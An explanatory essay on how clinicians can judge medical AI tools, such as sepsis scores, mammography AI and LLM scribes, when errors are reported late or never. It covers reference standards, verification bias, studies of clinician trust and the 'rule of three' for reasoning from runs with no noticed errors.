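# How clinicians can check medical AI outputs when nobody tells them about the errors

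## Medical AI outputs and the feedback clinicians get on them

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in data about a patient, such as blood results, a scan or a recorded conversation, and produces an output for a clinician to act on. Many such tools are already used in routine care. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health records, reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the second version of its model for predicting sepsis, the organ failure that can follow an infection. The clinicians who use these tools usually had no part in building them, and they may learn of a wrong output late or never. How much they could find out about errors depends a good deal on the kind of output.

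### Four kinds of output

The Epic model calculates a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for each adult in the emergency department or on a ward, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

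An image finding is a mark or a rating on a scan. Transpara, a commercial tool for breast screening, gives each mammogram a risk score of up to 10 and marks the suspicious region when the score is 8 or more. A treatment prediction is a forecast relevant to choosing a therapy. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) mention tools that one of them built with oncologists to predict survival and the side effects of treatment in head and neck cancer.

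The newest kind of output is generated text. A large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to produce text, can work as a scribe by drafting the clinical note from the conversation between doctor and patient. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week. These drafts can include things that nobody said, called hallucinations, and can leave out things that were said. In the paper's example, a note omits the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if the patient's chest pain returns.

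### What counts as the right answer

To call an output wrong, someone needs a way to establish what was true, known in research on medical tests as the reference standard. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting such research (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. That method can still err. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* notes that in diagnostic research generally, researchers can rarely determine the condition with complete certainty, so a study can only measure how well the tool and the reference standard agree.

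Risk scores are easiest to judge when they predict something that hospitals record anyway. The American College of Surgeons built its surgical risk calculator from the records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals. Those records contained each death and complication, so the developers could compare every prediction with what happened.

Sepsis is harder to confirm because no single test settles it. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which combine a suspected infection with worsening organ function. An infection counted as suspected if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so the standard depends partly on what clinicians did. The choice of criteria also affects how well a model appears to perform. Dutta and colleagues ran the Epic model on 198,494 hospital encounters, with the scores hidden from clinicians, and judged it against three common definitions of sepsis.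 Under Sepsis-3, 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, compared with 2.0% under a definition for public health surveillance and 1.2% under one for hospital quality reporting. The same model's AUROC, the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it, was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively.

A biopsy can confirm a cancer suspected on an image. Confirming that there was no cancer requires waiting, so large screening studies follow women for years. When no later event will settle the question, experts vote. One study of retinal photographs treated the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists as the correct answer.

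Follow-up cannot fully check a treatment prediction because it shows only the outcome of the treatment the patient received, not what would have happened with the alternatives. Developers sometimes compare the tool's advice with what doctors did instead. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (2026) includes such a comparison for five patients with ovarian cancer, with the caveat that the treatment on record was not necessarily the best one. A match is useful evidence that the tool follows past practice, but this is weaker than evidence that the advice was right.

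Open-ended text has no single correct version to check a draft against, since two good notes on the same visit can share hardly a sentence. Clinicians instead compare the text with its source and judge whether it is correct, complete and safe. Developers now also use LLMs for some of this grading. Specific details are easier to settle than the quality of the whole text. If two reviewers disagree about whether a note kept the emergency instruction, they can check the recording, but good clinicians differ on whether a note is complete enough. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists judged which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. The urologists had the same transcripts and guidelines, but their judgments agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

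Research on clinicians working with AI has concentrated on tasks where the correct answer is known. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 such studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. Of these, 88 were about diagnosis, where a reference standard was often available. Eleven dealt with documentation and other administrative work, and only four of those scored the output against an external correct answer. Nine of the eleven used interviews, observation or written comments, which can show whether clinicians like an AI scribe but reveal much less about whether its notes are accurate.

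### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

With a reference standard, researchers can sort patients into a table and count them. The table below scales Wong and colleagues' results for the Epic model at the University of Michigan to 1,000 patients, counting each hospital encounter as one patient. About 41 of the 1,000 had sepsis, and the researchers set the threshold at the score that would identify 60% of them.

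| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 25 of 41, or about 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 796 of 959, or 83%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 25 of 188, or 13%. A clinician who responds to every alert will therefore find sepsis roughly one time in eight.

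The low positive predictive value surprises people because the sensitivity and specificity look respectable. But patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by more than twenty to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false alarms. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 6 correct flags and about 168 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 3%.

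Sensitivity and specificity also vary. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that both depend on how patients present and which tests they have already had. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those thresholds, a patient with a score of 20 would be flagged at Michigan but not at Emory. Specificity at 60% sensitivity ranged from 0.83 to 0.96 across the four systems. Figures from another hospital or the vendor are therefore a rough guide to how a tool will perform locally.

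### Checking one output and checking the tool

All three measures describe a tool's behaviour across many patients, but a clinician at the bedside usually wants to know whether the output for this patient is correct.

Clinicians can check some AI outputs against other evidence. A biopsy can show whether a region the AI marked on a scan is a tumour, and a recording of the visit can show whether the doctor gave an instruction that appears in the AI's note. But one correct note is little evidence that the next thousand will be correct, and a good average across a thousand notes does not guarantee that the one on the screen is right.

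It is less clear what it would mean to check a single risk score. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, explain that an estimated risk is the probability of an event among people who share the patient's values on the model's inputs. One patient's outcome alone therefore can't confirm or refute the estimate. If a woman with an estimated 10% risk of ovarian cancer turns out to have it, the estimate may still have been sound, because a sound 10% estimate means that about one in ten such women will have the disease.

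The same paper reports an experiment on how far such numbers can be trusted for a single patient. The researchers trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They varied the training sample, the modelling method, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the patients, then applied every model to the same 100 real patients. The models did well as a group, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but their estimates for a single patient varied widely. Even with 10,000 (synthetic) patients in each training set, the middle 95% of the estimates for one patient spanned 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the common decision threshold of 10% risk, an average of 11% of the models would have led to a different decision from the majority. A hospital that buys one model sees only that model's estimate for each patient, not how much the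 estimates vary between models.

Barreñada and colleagues still support using prediction models. They argue that a decision rule can benefit patients as a group even if the individual estimates are unreliable, and that this benefit is enough to justify using it. This seems right for a hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool, but it is less helpful to a clinician deciding how much weight to give a single estimate. They advise that clinician to consider the model's output without being bound by it.

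### How news of an error arrives

Error feedback is information a clinician receives showing that a particular output was wrong. Sometimes it is immediate. If a mammography tool marks a surgical clip or a fold of skin, the radiologist can see the mistake and disregard it. Immediate feedback mostly concerns false marks like these, because when a tool misses a tumour, no mark on the screen draws the radiologist's attention to the error.

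Missed tumours come to light later, when the patient returns with symptoms or attends the next screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) studied 46 cancers from a Norwegian screening programme, each diagnosed between a negative screening and the next scheduled one, and ran the AI tool Transpara on the original images. The tool gave 19 of the cancers a low score and therefore no mark. It marked the wrong place in another 11 and the right place in 16. If the tool had been in use at the time, its users would have waited up to two years to learn of its errors. A low score can also be a reasonable reading of the image even when the woman turns out to have cancer. Three radiologists who reviewed the images, knowing where each tumour was, judged that 19 of the 46 cancers had shown nothing at that spot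 to justify calling the woman back.

The delay has a large effect on how good a tool appears. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past screenings from the UK, with 39 months of follow-up. Screening had caught 876 cancers at the time, and another 1,125 turned up afterwards. The system's sensitivity was 0.913 for the first 876 cancers but fell to 0.541 when the later ones were included. These rates imply about 76 misses that someone could have identified straight away and roughly 840 more that emerged over the next three years. Some of the later tumours may not have existed at the time of screening. Still, a department that stopped counting when the screening episode closed would have put sensitivity above 90%, an example of verification bias.

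Treatment can completely hide an error. Suppose a patient's sepsis score is high at noon, the patient gets antibiotics at one, and by evening there is no sepsis. The chart looks the same whether the antibiotics prevented sepsis or the patient was never going to develop it.

Some feedback never reaches the clinician. In the hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, patients went home from the emergency department without admission to that hospital in 68.1% of encounters. If one of those patients had a low score and fell ill with sepsis two days later in another city, the physician who relied on the score might never hear about it. Omissions in generated text can also go unnoticed. If a note leaves out the chest-pain instruction, a doctor who reads it months later finds a fluent note with no sign that anything is missing.

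### What a clinician may not know about the tool

A clinician who gets little feedback on a tool's outputs might hope to judge the tool itself, which requires knowing what data it was trained on, how its developers built it, and how it arrives at a particular prediction.

A tool's training data limits where it can be expected to work. Marai and colleagues describe physicians who trusted a tool that outlines the colon on scans. Its developers had tested it on a fairly large dataset from three imaging machines, and the physicians probably did not know how little variety that might represent. Epic developed the second version of its sepsis model with data from three health systems, and Dutta and colleagues then retrained it on about 250,000 encounters from their own hospitals. Two hospitals with the same product can therefore be running models trained on different data.

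A model's construction covers the choice of inputs, target and method. The first version of the Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its poor results in outside tests. A score built that way can merely reflect what the physician already suspects. Such details are hard to get on the ward. Epic makes a full account of the model's development available to its customers, which in practice means hospitals. Wong and colleagues quote accuracy figures from Epic's own testing, which they received in a Microsoft Teams meeting.

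Someone could know all of that and still be unable to say why a particular patient's score is 43. The second version of the Epic model adds up the results of many small decision trees, and a list of its inputs does not show which of them raised the score. Some developers put an explanation on the screen. Marai and colleagues discuss a cancer tool that uses a digital twin, a computer model of the individual patient. It displays a gallery of the most similar earlier patients, which reflects fairly closely how the model makes its predictions. The people who had helped build the tool liked the gallery, but the wider group of users did not use it and saw no value in it.

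## How clinicians come to trust a tool they know little about

A clinician who knows little about how a tool works still has to decide how far to rely on it. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) asked 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare whether they would trust AI recommendations for different kinds of patient (*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*). Forty-three (75%) would trust them for a stable patient on a ward, and 25 (44%) would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Thirty-five of the 57 had never used AI in clinical practice, so they must have based their answers on something other than experience with such a tool.

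Clinicians can examine any reason for trusting a tool by asking whether that reason would be different if the tool were often wrong. A test on the hospital's own patients is much better evidence of accuracy than a manufacturer's fame, because a tool that was often wrong would probably have done worse on the test, while its manufacturer would still be famous.

### The maker, the hospital and earlier tests

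In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai and colleagues discuss head and neck cancer tools that one of them built with oncologists. They report that clinicians around the world, as well as patients and their families, consult the public versions when making decisions. The team's own clinicians attribute this to the tools' validation on large datasets from several international centres. Marai and colleagues think it also reflects a kind of faith in the organisation behind a model.

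Validation and reputation are different grounds for trust, though they often come together. Validation is evidence that a tool is accurate for the patients it was tested on, and for other patients to the extent that they resemble the test group. A good reputation suggests that the maker has competent staff and something to lose, which is a reason to expect careful work but little evidence about any one product. Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, was made by IBM, one of the best-known names in computing. Marai and colleagues recall that the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center let its contract with IBM expire in 2017 before anyone there had used Watson on patients, and that the system failed because its recommendations were inaccurate, unsafe and biased. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, note that Watson's reliability also differed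 between Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

Clinicians may also trust a tool because their hospital installed it. The installation is good evidence that the tool works there if the hospital first ran it on its own patients and compared the outputs with a reference standard. If the tool came with the records system and someone just switched it on, the installation mostly shows that the hospital trusted the vendor. A clinician can find out which of these happened by asking for the local results.

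### Colleagues, usefulness and fluent wording

In the 11 interviews that Darla and colleagues held alongside their survey, clinicians consistently preferred to learn a new system from "super users", colleagues who give others hands-on help. Super users can explain what an alert means and may know when the tool does badly. But a colleague's confidence is independent evidence of the tool's accuracy only if that colleague has learned about errors in a way the clinician has not. For example, ten physicians who never heard what happened to the patients a sepsis score missed know no more about those patients than one such physician does.

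Even people who build AI seem to trust a tool because it is useful. Marai and colleagues admit that in 2024 one of their groups began using bin2cell, a model that outlines cells in biological images, without checking how anyone had validated it. The model did what they needed reasonably well. A year later the same group built a neural network for finding regions of interest in 3D microscope images, and several organisations were eager to use it months before the validation was finished. Neither tool was for bedside use. Still, if researchers who write about over-reliance skip the check when a tool is useful, busy clinicians can hardly be expected to do better.

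Usefulness shows that a tool saves work or fills a gap. Marai and colleagues compare most people's interest in the inner workings of AI with their own interest in spam filters. They say that the filter works 90% of the time, that they can handle its failures, and that they switch to another platform if the failures become too annoying. The comparison describes people's behavior well, but users can see the junk mail that a filter misses, while clinicians may not find out that a sepsis score missed a patient who has since gone home.

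Clinicians may trust generated text because it reads well. A human colleague's fluency is weak but real evidence of knowledge, because people usually have trouble writing smoothly about a subject they don't know. This doesn't hold for an LLM, which can describe an examination that never took place as confidently as one that did. Marai and colleagues point out that plausible errors are hard to spot without expertise or fact-checking.

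In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested how clinicians respond to AI advice. They recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel and showed each of them 21 short fictional cases. GPT-4 had drafted a diagnosis and recommendation for each case. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one and answered three questions about trust on a scale from 1 to 7 before learning whether the recommendation was correct.

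Participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower on average than in the correct ones, so they seem to have sensed a problem. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). The sample was small, and the researchers had no independent check of anyone's credentials. They also did not assign correct and wrong advice to the cases at random, so some of the difference in trust may come from the cases themselves. Even so, the result suggests that clinicians should not count on a feeling of doubt to keep them from accepting wrong advice.

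### Personal experience

Clinicians who have used a tool for months may feel that they no longer need to rely on what others say about it. In the same experiment, both series of cases opened with four correct recommendations. In one series, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over those four, then fell to 3.56 at the first wrong recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues also found that when a participant's trust in one recommendation was one point higher, their trust in the next was about 0.27 points higher, after adjusting for whether the next recommendation was correct and how difficult the case seemed.

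This may be because people carry their impression of the AI from one case into the next. Some people may also give generous ratings throughout, which would produce the same association, and the researchers say they cannot separate the two explanations with their data. If the first is even partly right, a clinician's trust in today's output depends partly on yesterday's. That is reasonable when yesterday's output turned out to be correct, but less so when the clinician knows only that nothing seemed to go wrong.

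The participants in this experiment learned the truth after every case, so their experience was some guide to the tool's accuracy. On a ward, only the errors that clinicians happen to see affect their trust, and those affect it a lot. Strong and colleagues found studies in which trust collapsed after clinicians saw an AI make a mistake, even though its accuracy stayed within the expected range. This kind of experience can make people too suspicious of a decent tool whose errors are conspicuous, and too comfortable with a poor one whose errors are hard to see.

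What clinicians say about their trust may also differ from what they do. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 relied at least partly on asking people about it, and only 6 measured whether trust matched the AI's correctness. At Emory, 79% of respondents agreed that over-reliance on AI endangers patients, and 47% agreed that AI gives reliable insights. One nurse said, "I only trust AI 50%." An emergency physician described their attitude as "trust, but verify" and said the output needs to make logical sense. These attitudes are sensible, but the clinicians were responding to mock alerts and hypothetical patients, and asking whether an output makes sense will miss errors that seem plausible.

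### Predictions that the developers knew were wrong

The most troubling case in *Healthy skepticism in AI* is the digital twin for head and neck cancer. Most users ignored its gallery of similar patients. In 2025 the developers noticed that clinicians were trusting its predictions unconditionally, even in cases where the developers knew that some of the predictions were incorrect.

The developers had thought about the danger. Their design shows a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon to indicate how much data supports a recommendation. It also shows a second prediction beside the twin's, based on the most similar earlier patients, so that a disagreement might make the clinician pause. *DITTO* (2024), the paper that introduced the twin, reports very positive feedback from clinicians and describes case studies in which differences between the tool's two models led to interesting discussions about treatment.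 Both findings may well be right, but clinicians can like a tool and discuss it thoughtfully in a session with its developers, and still simply accept what it shows them on an ordinary day.

How often this happens is unknown. Marai and colleagues describe a case from their own work in an article that argues for more research on over-reliance. They don't say how many clinicians were involved or how many predictions were wrong, so the case shows that such trust occurs but can't be used to estimate how often.

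### Why trust survives contrary evidence

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians would correct themselves if they could see the outcomes. It reports two experiments with people who said they worked as doctors, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The participants imagined treating an invented rare disease with an invented drug whose effectiveness had not yet been proven. Each participant saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

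In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both groups was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%. On average, the physicians gave ratings of 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other.

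In the second experiment, with 118 different physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. The correct rating was now 0, but the average ratings were 67.6 and 47.2. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study with ordinary internet users, and medical training did not prevent it here.

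The physicians' own decisions help explain why the evidence failed to correct them. The table below shows, in rounded numbers, what a physician would see on average after treating each group at the rates in the experiments.

| Experiment and AI label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, high sensitivity | 27 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
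| Drug works, low sensitivity | 17 | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| Drug does nothing, high sensitivity | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Drug does nothing, low sensitivity | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 |

When the drug works, about 65% of the patients labelled highly sensitive recover, compared with 48% of the others. The first group does better only because more of them got the drug, but the difference makes the label look right. To see this, the physician would have to compare only the treated patients, of whom 19 of 27 in the first group and 12 of 17 in the second recovered, or about 70% in each.

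When the drug does nothing, the two groups recover equally often, so counting recoveries would show that the AI's label is wrong. But patients who get the drug and recover stand out, and the physician sees 16 of them in the group that the AI favours and 8 in the other. Patients who recovered without the drug could show that it is useless, but the favoured group has only about five of them.

The ratings fit this account. In both experiments, physicians who gave the drug to more of the low-sensitivity patients also tended to rate it as more effective in those patients (the correlation was 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second). The causation could also run the other way, since a physician who already thinks the drug works will give it more often.

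Something similar can happen in a clinic. If an oncologist gives a therapy mainly to patients who a tool predicts will respond, most of the responses she sees will be in those patients, whether or not the tool can predict response. She also has less chance than the physicians in the experiment to find out whether it can, because she cannot withhold a treatment just to test a prediction.

Enthusiasm for AI does not seem to explain the results. In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitude toward AI nor their rating of this AI's reliability had a detectable effect on how often they gave the drug.

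Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The disease was unfamiliar, so the physicians could not check the label against their own knowledge. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The instructions did not mention whether anyone had validated the AI, and the researchers think participants probably assumed someone had. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions, which involve more information and more than two options.

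Deference explains the physicians' treatment decisions better than it explains their ratings. A physician can sensibly follow a label while treating patients and still notice at the end that patients did equally well without the drug. Deference also does not easily explain the rating of 47.2 in the second experiment. The AI had labelled those patients as unlikely to benefit much, and the outcomes showed no benefit, but the physicians still rated the drug as moderately effective.

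### Explanation or demonstrated reliability

Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether a clinician can be justified in trusting a black box, a tool whose reasoning nobody can follow.

People who want medical AI to explain its outputs often compare it to a human expert. A physician can ask a cardiologist whether she took the patient's kidney disease into account and how much it mattered, then judge whether the answer is medically sound. The physician can't get such answers from a black box, so its outputs are difficult to challenge. Clinicians seem to want explanations. All 57 respondents at Emory rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% said that understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust.

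Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients, probably because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the score to decide who could go home would have endangered those patients. The network was more accurate than the alternatives, but the researchers preferred a simpler model whose weight for asthma people could see and correct.

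The other side replies that medicine has never demanded explanations consistently. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both because patients got better. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't.

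Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations of an algorithm's output can raise the same problem of trust as the algorithm itself. Suppose a second program produces a heat map meant to show which parts of a mole led an algorithm to diagnose skin cancer. The picture may be appealing, but the physician still needs a reason to believe that it correctly represents what the algorithm did, and the second program can be as hard to inspect as the first.

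They propose a different basis, which they call computational reliabilism. They argue that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a black box calculates chemotherapy doses, and staff who cannot follow the calculation are still justified in trusting the dose if the system is reliable.

This answers the demand for explanations only if someone can show that the condition holds. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence:

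- verification and validation, meaning comparison of the system's results with known solutions and with real data
- robustness analysis, to find out whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how the model was built
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgment of experts

The paper proposes transparency as a further indicator, but it is not quite consistent about this. It says in one place that reliabilism does not require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. Either way, reliabilism is demanding, because a clinician who says "I don't need to know how it works, because it works" is making a claim about accuracy and needs to give some evidence for it.

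Those who favor reliability also have an answer to the pneumonia case. The network may have accurately predicted asthma patients' risk of dying under the usual care. The danger was in using that prediction to decide who needs that care, because nobody had shown that it was reliable for that purpose. This answer seems correct, but the researchers knew what to worry about because they could see the odd result for asthma. Explanations may be useful for suggesting what to test, even if they can't replace the test. Experiments on whether they help clinicians judge individual outputs have had mixed results.

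A reliable output does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once to prevent an infection, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups may fully believe the prediction and say they are putting safety first. Justified belief in an output is therefore necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) welcome this limit and find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling, but they still see reasons to fear such algorithms.

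Most of this evidence, like the details of a tool's construction, is held by the vendor or the hospital. Experts can help if they have examined the tool and not just used it. The evidence a clinician is most likely to have first-hand is the tool's history of use, which needs careful interpretation because it includes failures only if somebody found them.

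## What a record without noticed errors shows

A clinician who uses an AI tool often sees a long run of patients in whom nothing seems to go wrong. This is some evidence that the tool is accurate. How strong it is depends on what share of any errors the clinician would have noticed, and on whether those patients were a fair test of the tool.

### The rule of three

The calculation is simplest if someone checks every output against the correct answer. Suppose a tool is wrong in a proportion p of its uses, and errors occur independently of one another. The probability that n outputs in a row are correct is then (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 5%, a run of 100 correct outputs has a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so a clinician who sees such a run can be fairly sure that the true rate is below 5%. At an error rate of 1%, the same run has a probability of 37%, so it would not be surprising.

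The upper bound is the error rate p at which n checked outputs would have only a 5% chance of containing no errors. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. The bound is therefore about 3% after 100 checked outputs and 1% after 300. For short runs, 3/n is slightly too high. With 20 outputs it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.

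Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983, in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in 1995, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, using well-known reports of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the reports mentioned an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound for that injury ranged from 0.4% of operations in one report to 12% in another. The second figure is higher because those surgeons had operated on fewer people, and it doesn't show that they were more dangerous.

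The bound does not mean that the error rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what else is known about the tool. The bound is also not an estimate of the error rate. For example, if one AI scribe has produced 300 checked notes with no errors and another has produced 2,000 with 10 errors, the upper bounds are about 1% and 0.85%. A hospital that chose the scribe with the smaller bound would pick the second, even though the first had no errors in its checked notes.

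*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that basing decisions on the upper bound out of caution can backfire in this way. It recommends starting from a prior, a statement of how probable each error rate seemed before the run began, and updating it with the data. The prior should contain real information, because different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting decisions. After 300 clean outputs, one common "ignorant" prior gives an expected error rate of 0.33% and another gives 0.17%.

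### Errors that nobody notices

Clinicians rarely check every output, so they may miss errors. Let p be the error rate and d the probability that the people using a tool recognise a wrong output as wrong. The probability that an output is wrong and someone notices is then p × d. If nobody notices an error in n outputs, the rule of three limits p × d to about 3/n, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/(nd).

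The table below shows the effect of d. The middle column gives the upper bound after 300 quiet uses, meaning uses in which nobody noticed an error. The last column shows how many times more likely a run of 100 quiet uses is with a tool that is wrong 1% of the time than with one that is wrong 5% of the time.

| Share of errors noticed (d) | Upper bound on the error rate after 300 quiet uses | Likelihood of 100 quiet uses at a 1% error rate, relative to 5% |
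|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 62 times |
| 0.5 | 2% | 7.6 times |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.5 times |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1.04 times |
| 0 | none | the same |

If users notice every error, 100 uses without a noticed error are strong evidence that the tool is the better one, favoring it by 62 to 1. If users notice only a tenth of errors, the worse tool would also get through 100 uses without a noticed error 61% of the time, compared with 90% for the better tool. About 1,030 such uses would then be needed to reach 62 to 1.

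Suppose a clinician has read unfavourable reports about a tool and initially thinks a 5% error rate is four times as probable as a 1% rate. She then uses the tool 100 times without noticing an error. If she would have noticed any error, she should now favour the 1% rate by about 15 to 1. If she would have noticed only a tenth of the errors, she should still favour the 5% rate, by 2.7 to 1.

The record cannot show d, the share of errors that users notice. If a tool is wrong once in a hundred uses and its users notice every error, it leaves the same record on average as a tool that is wrong once in ten uses and whose users notice one error in ten. To tell the two apart, a clinician needs other evidence, such as experiments that count how many known errors clinicians catch.

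A single value of d can also mislead, because people notice some kinds of error much more easily than others. A doctor reading an AI scribe's draft will probably notice a drug she has never prescribed, but she is less likely to notice that a sentence about the patient's allergy is missing. After 300 notes in which she notices no errors, she can put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of invented drugs if she would always spot them, but she has hardly any bound on omissions. Adding her colleagues' notes to the count tightens the bound on omissions if each doctor notices a tenth of them, but it doesn't help with errors that nobody notices.

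The rule also assumes that errors are independent, and software errors often aren't. If a program misreads the code for one diagnosis, it may give a wrong score every time that code appears and a correct score otherwise. Checking the scores of three hundred patients without that diagnosis, however carefully, would not reveal the fault.

### Rare conditions

A tool that looks for a rare disease can be used many times and still produce little evidence about missed cases. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 1% of them have. Only about 10 patients can show whether it misses the disease. If everyone receives perfect follow-up and the tool has found all 10, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26% (the shortcut would give 30%). Even a tool that misses a tenth of all cases would find all 10 about 35% of the time.

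If doctors hear about only half of the cases the tool misses, the bound doubles to 52%. With perfect follow-up, lowering the bound to 5% would require the tool to find 59 cases in a row, which at this prevalence means screening about 5,900 patients.

High overall accuracy does not show that a program can detect disease. If 10 of 1,000 patients were ill, a program that labeled every patient healthy would be right for 990 of them, and a clinician who used it a few times a week could go months before it misclassified one of their patients.

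### Checking only the patients whom the tool flags

If doctors investigate only the patients the tool flags, they may see few of its misses, even for a common condition. The second version of the Epic model flagged 188 of every 1,000 patients at Michigan, catching 25 cases of sepsis and missing 16. If doctors tested only the flagged patients, they would find 25 cases and no misses, so the sensitivity would appear to be 100% when it is about 60%. If they later heard about 4 of the 16 missed patients, it would still appear to be 86%.

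This is verification bias, the distortion that arises when only some outputs, usually the positive ones, are compared with the reference standard. The positive predictive value would still be correct, at 13%, because it concerns only flagged patients. But specificity would look far too low, because the only patients confirmed to be free of sepsis would be the 163 false alarms. A hospital can correct the distorted figures if it also checks a sample of unflagged patients.

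A study that collects data on every patient can still miss errors if its reference standard depends on what doctors noticed. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria could not count patients whose sepsis nobody treated. If the model and the doctors both missed a patient's sepsis, the study recorded no error.

They also had to exclude patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the score in that situation. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the encounters with sepsis. The threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would therefore have given a usable warning before onset in only about 42% of all sepsis cases. A study of the score can reasonably exclude patients who had no usable score, but a doctor who wants to know how many septic patients will get no warning needs the 42% figure.

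### Treatment that changes the outcome

A correct prediction can look wrong if it prompts treatment that prevents the predicted illness. Suppose the 188 flagged patients all receive early treatment, and it prevents sepsis in 10 of the 25 who would have developed it. The charts then show only 15 cases among the flagged patients, and the positive predictive value drops from 13% to 8%. The apparent sensitivity also falls, from 61% to 48%, because 10 correct warnings now count as false alarms and the 16 missed cases remain. A hospital that judged the tool by these figures might switch it off even though it had helped prevent 10 cases of sepsis.

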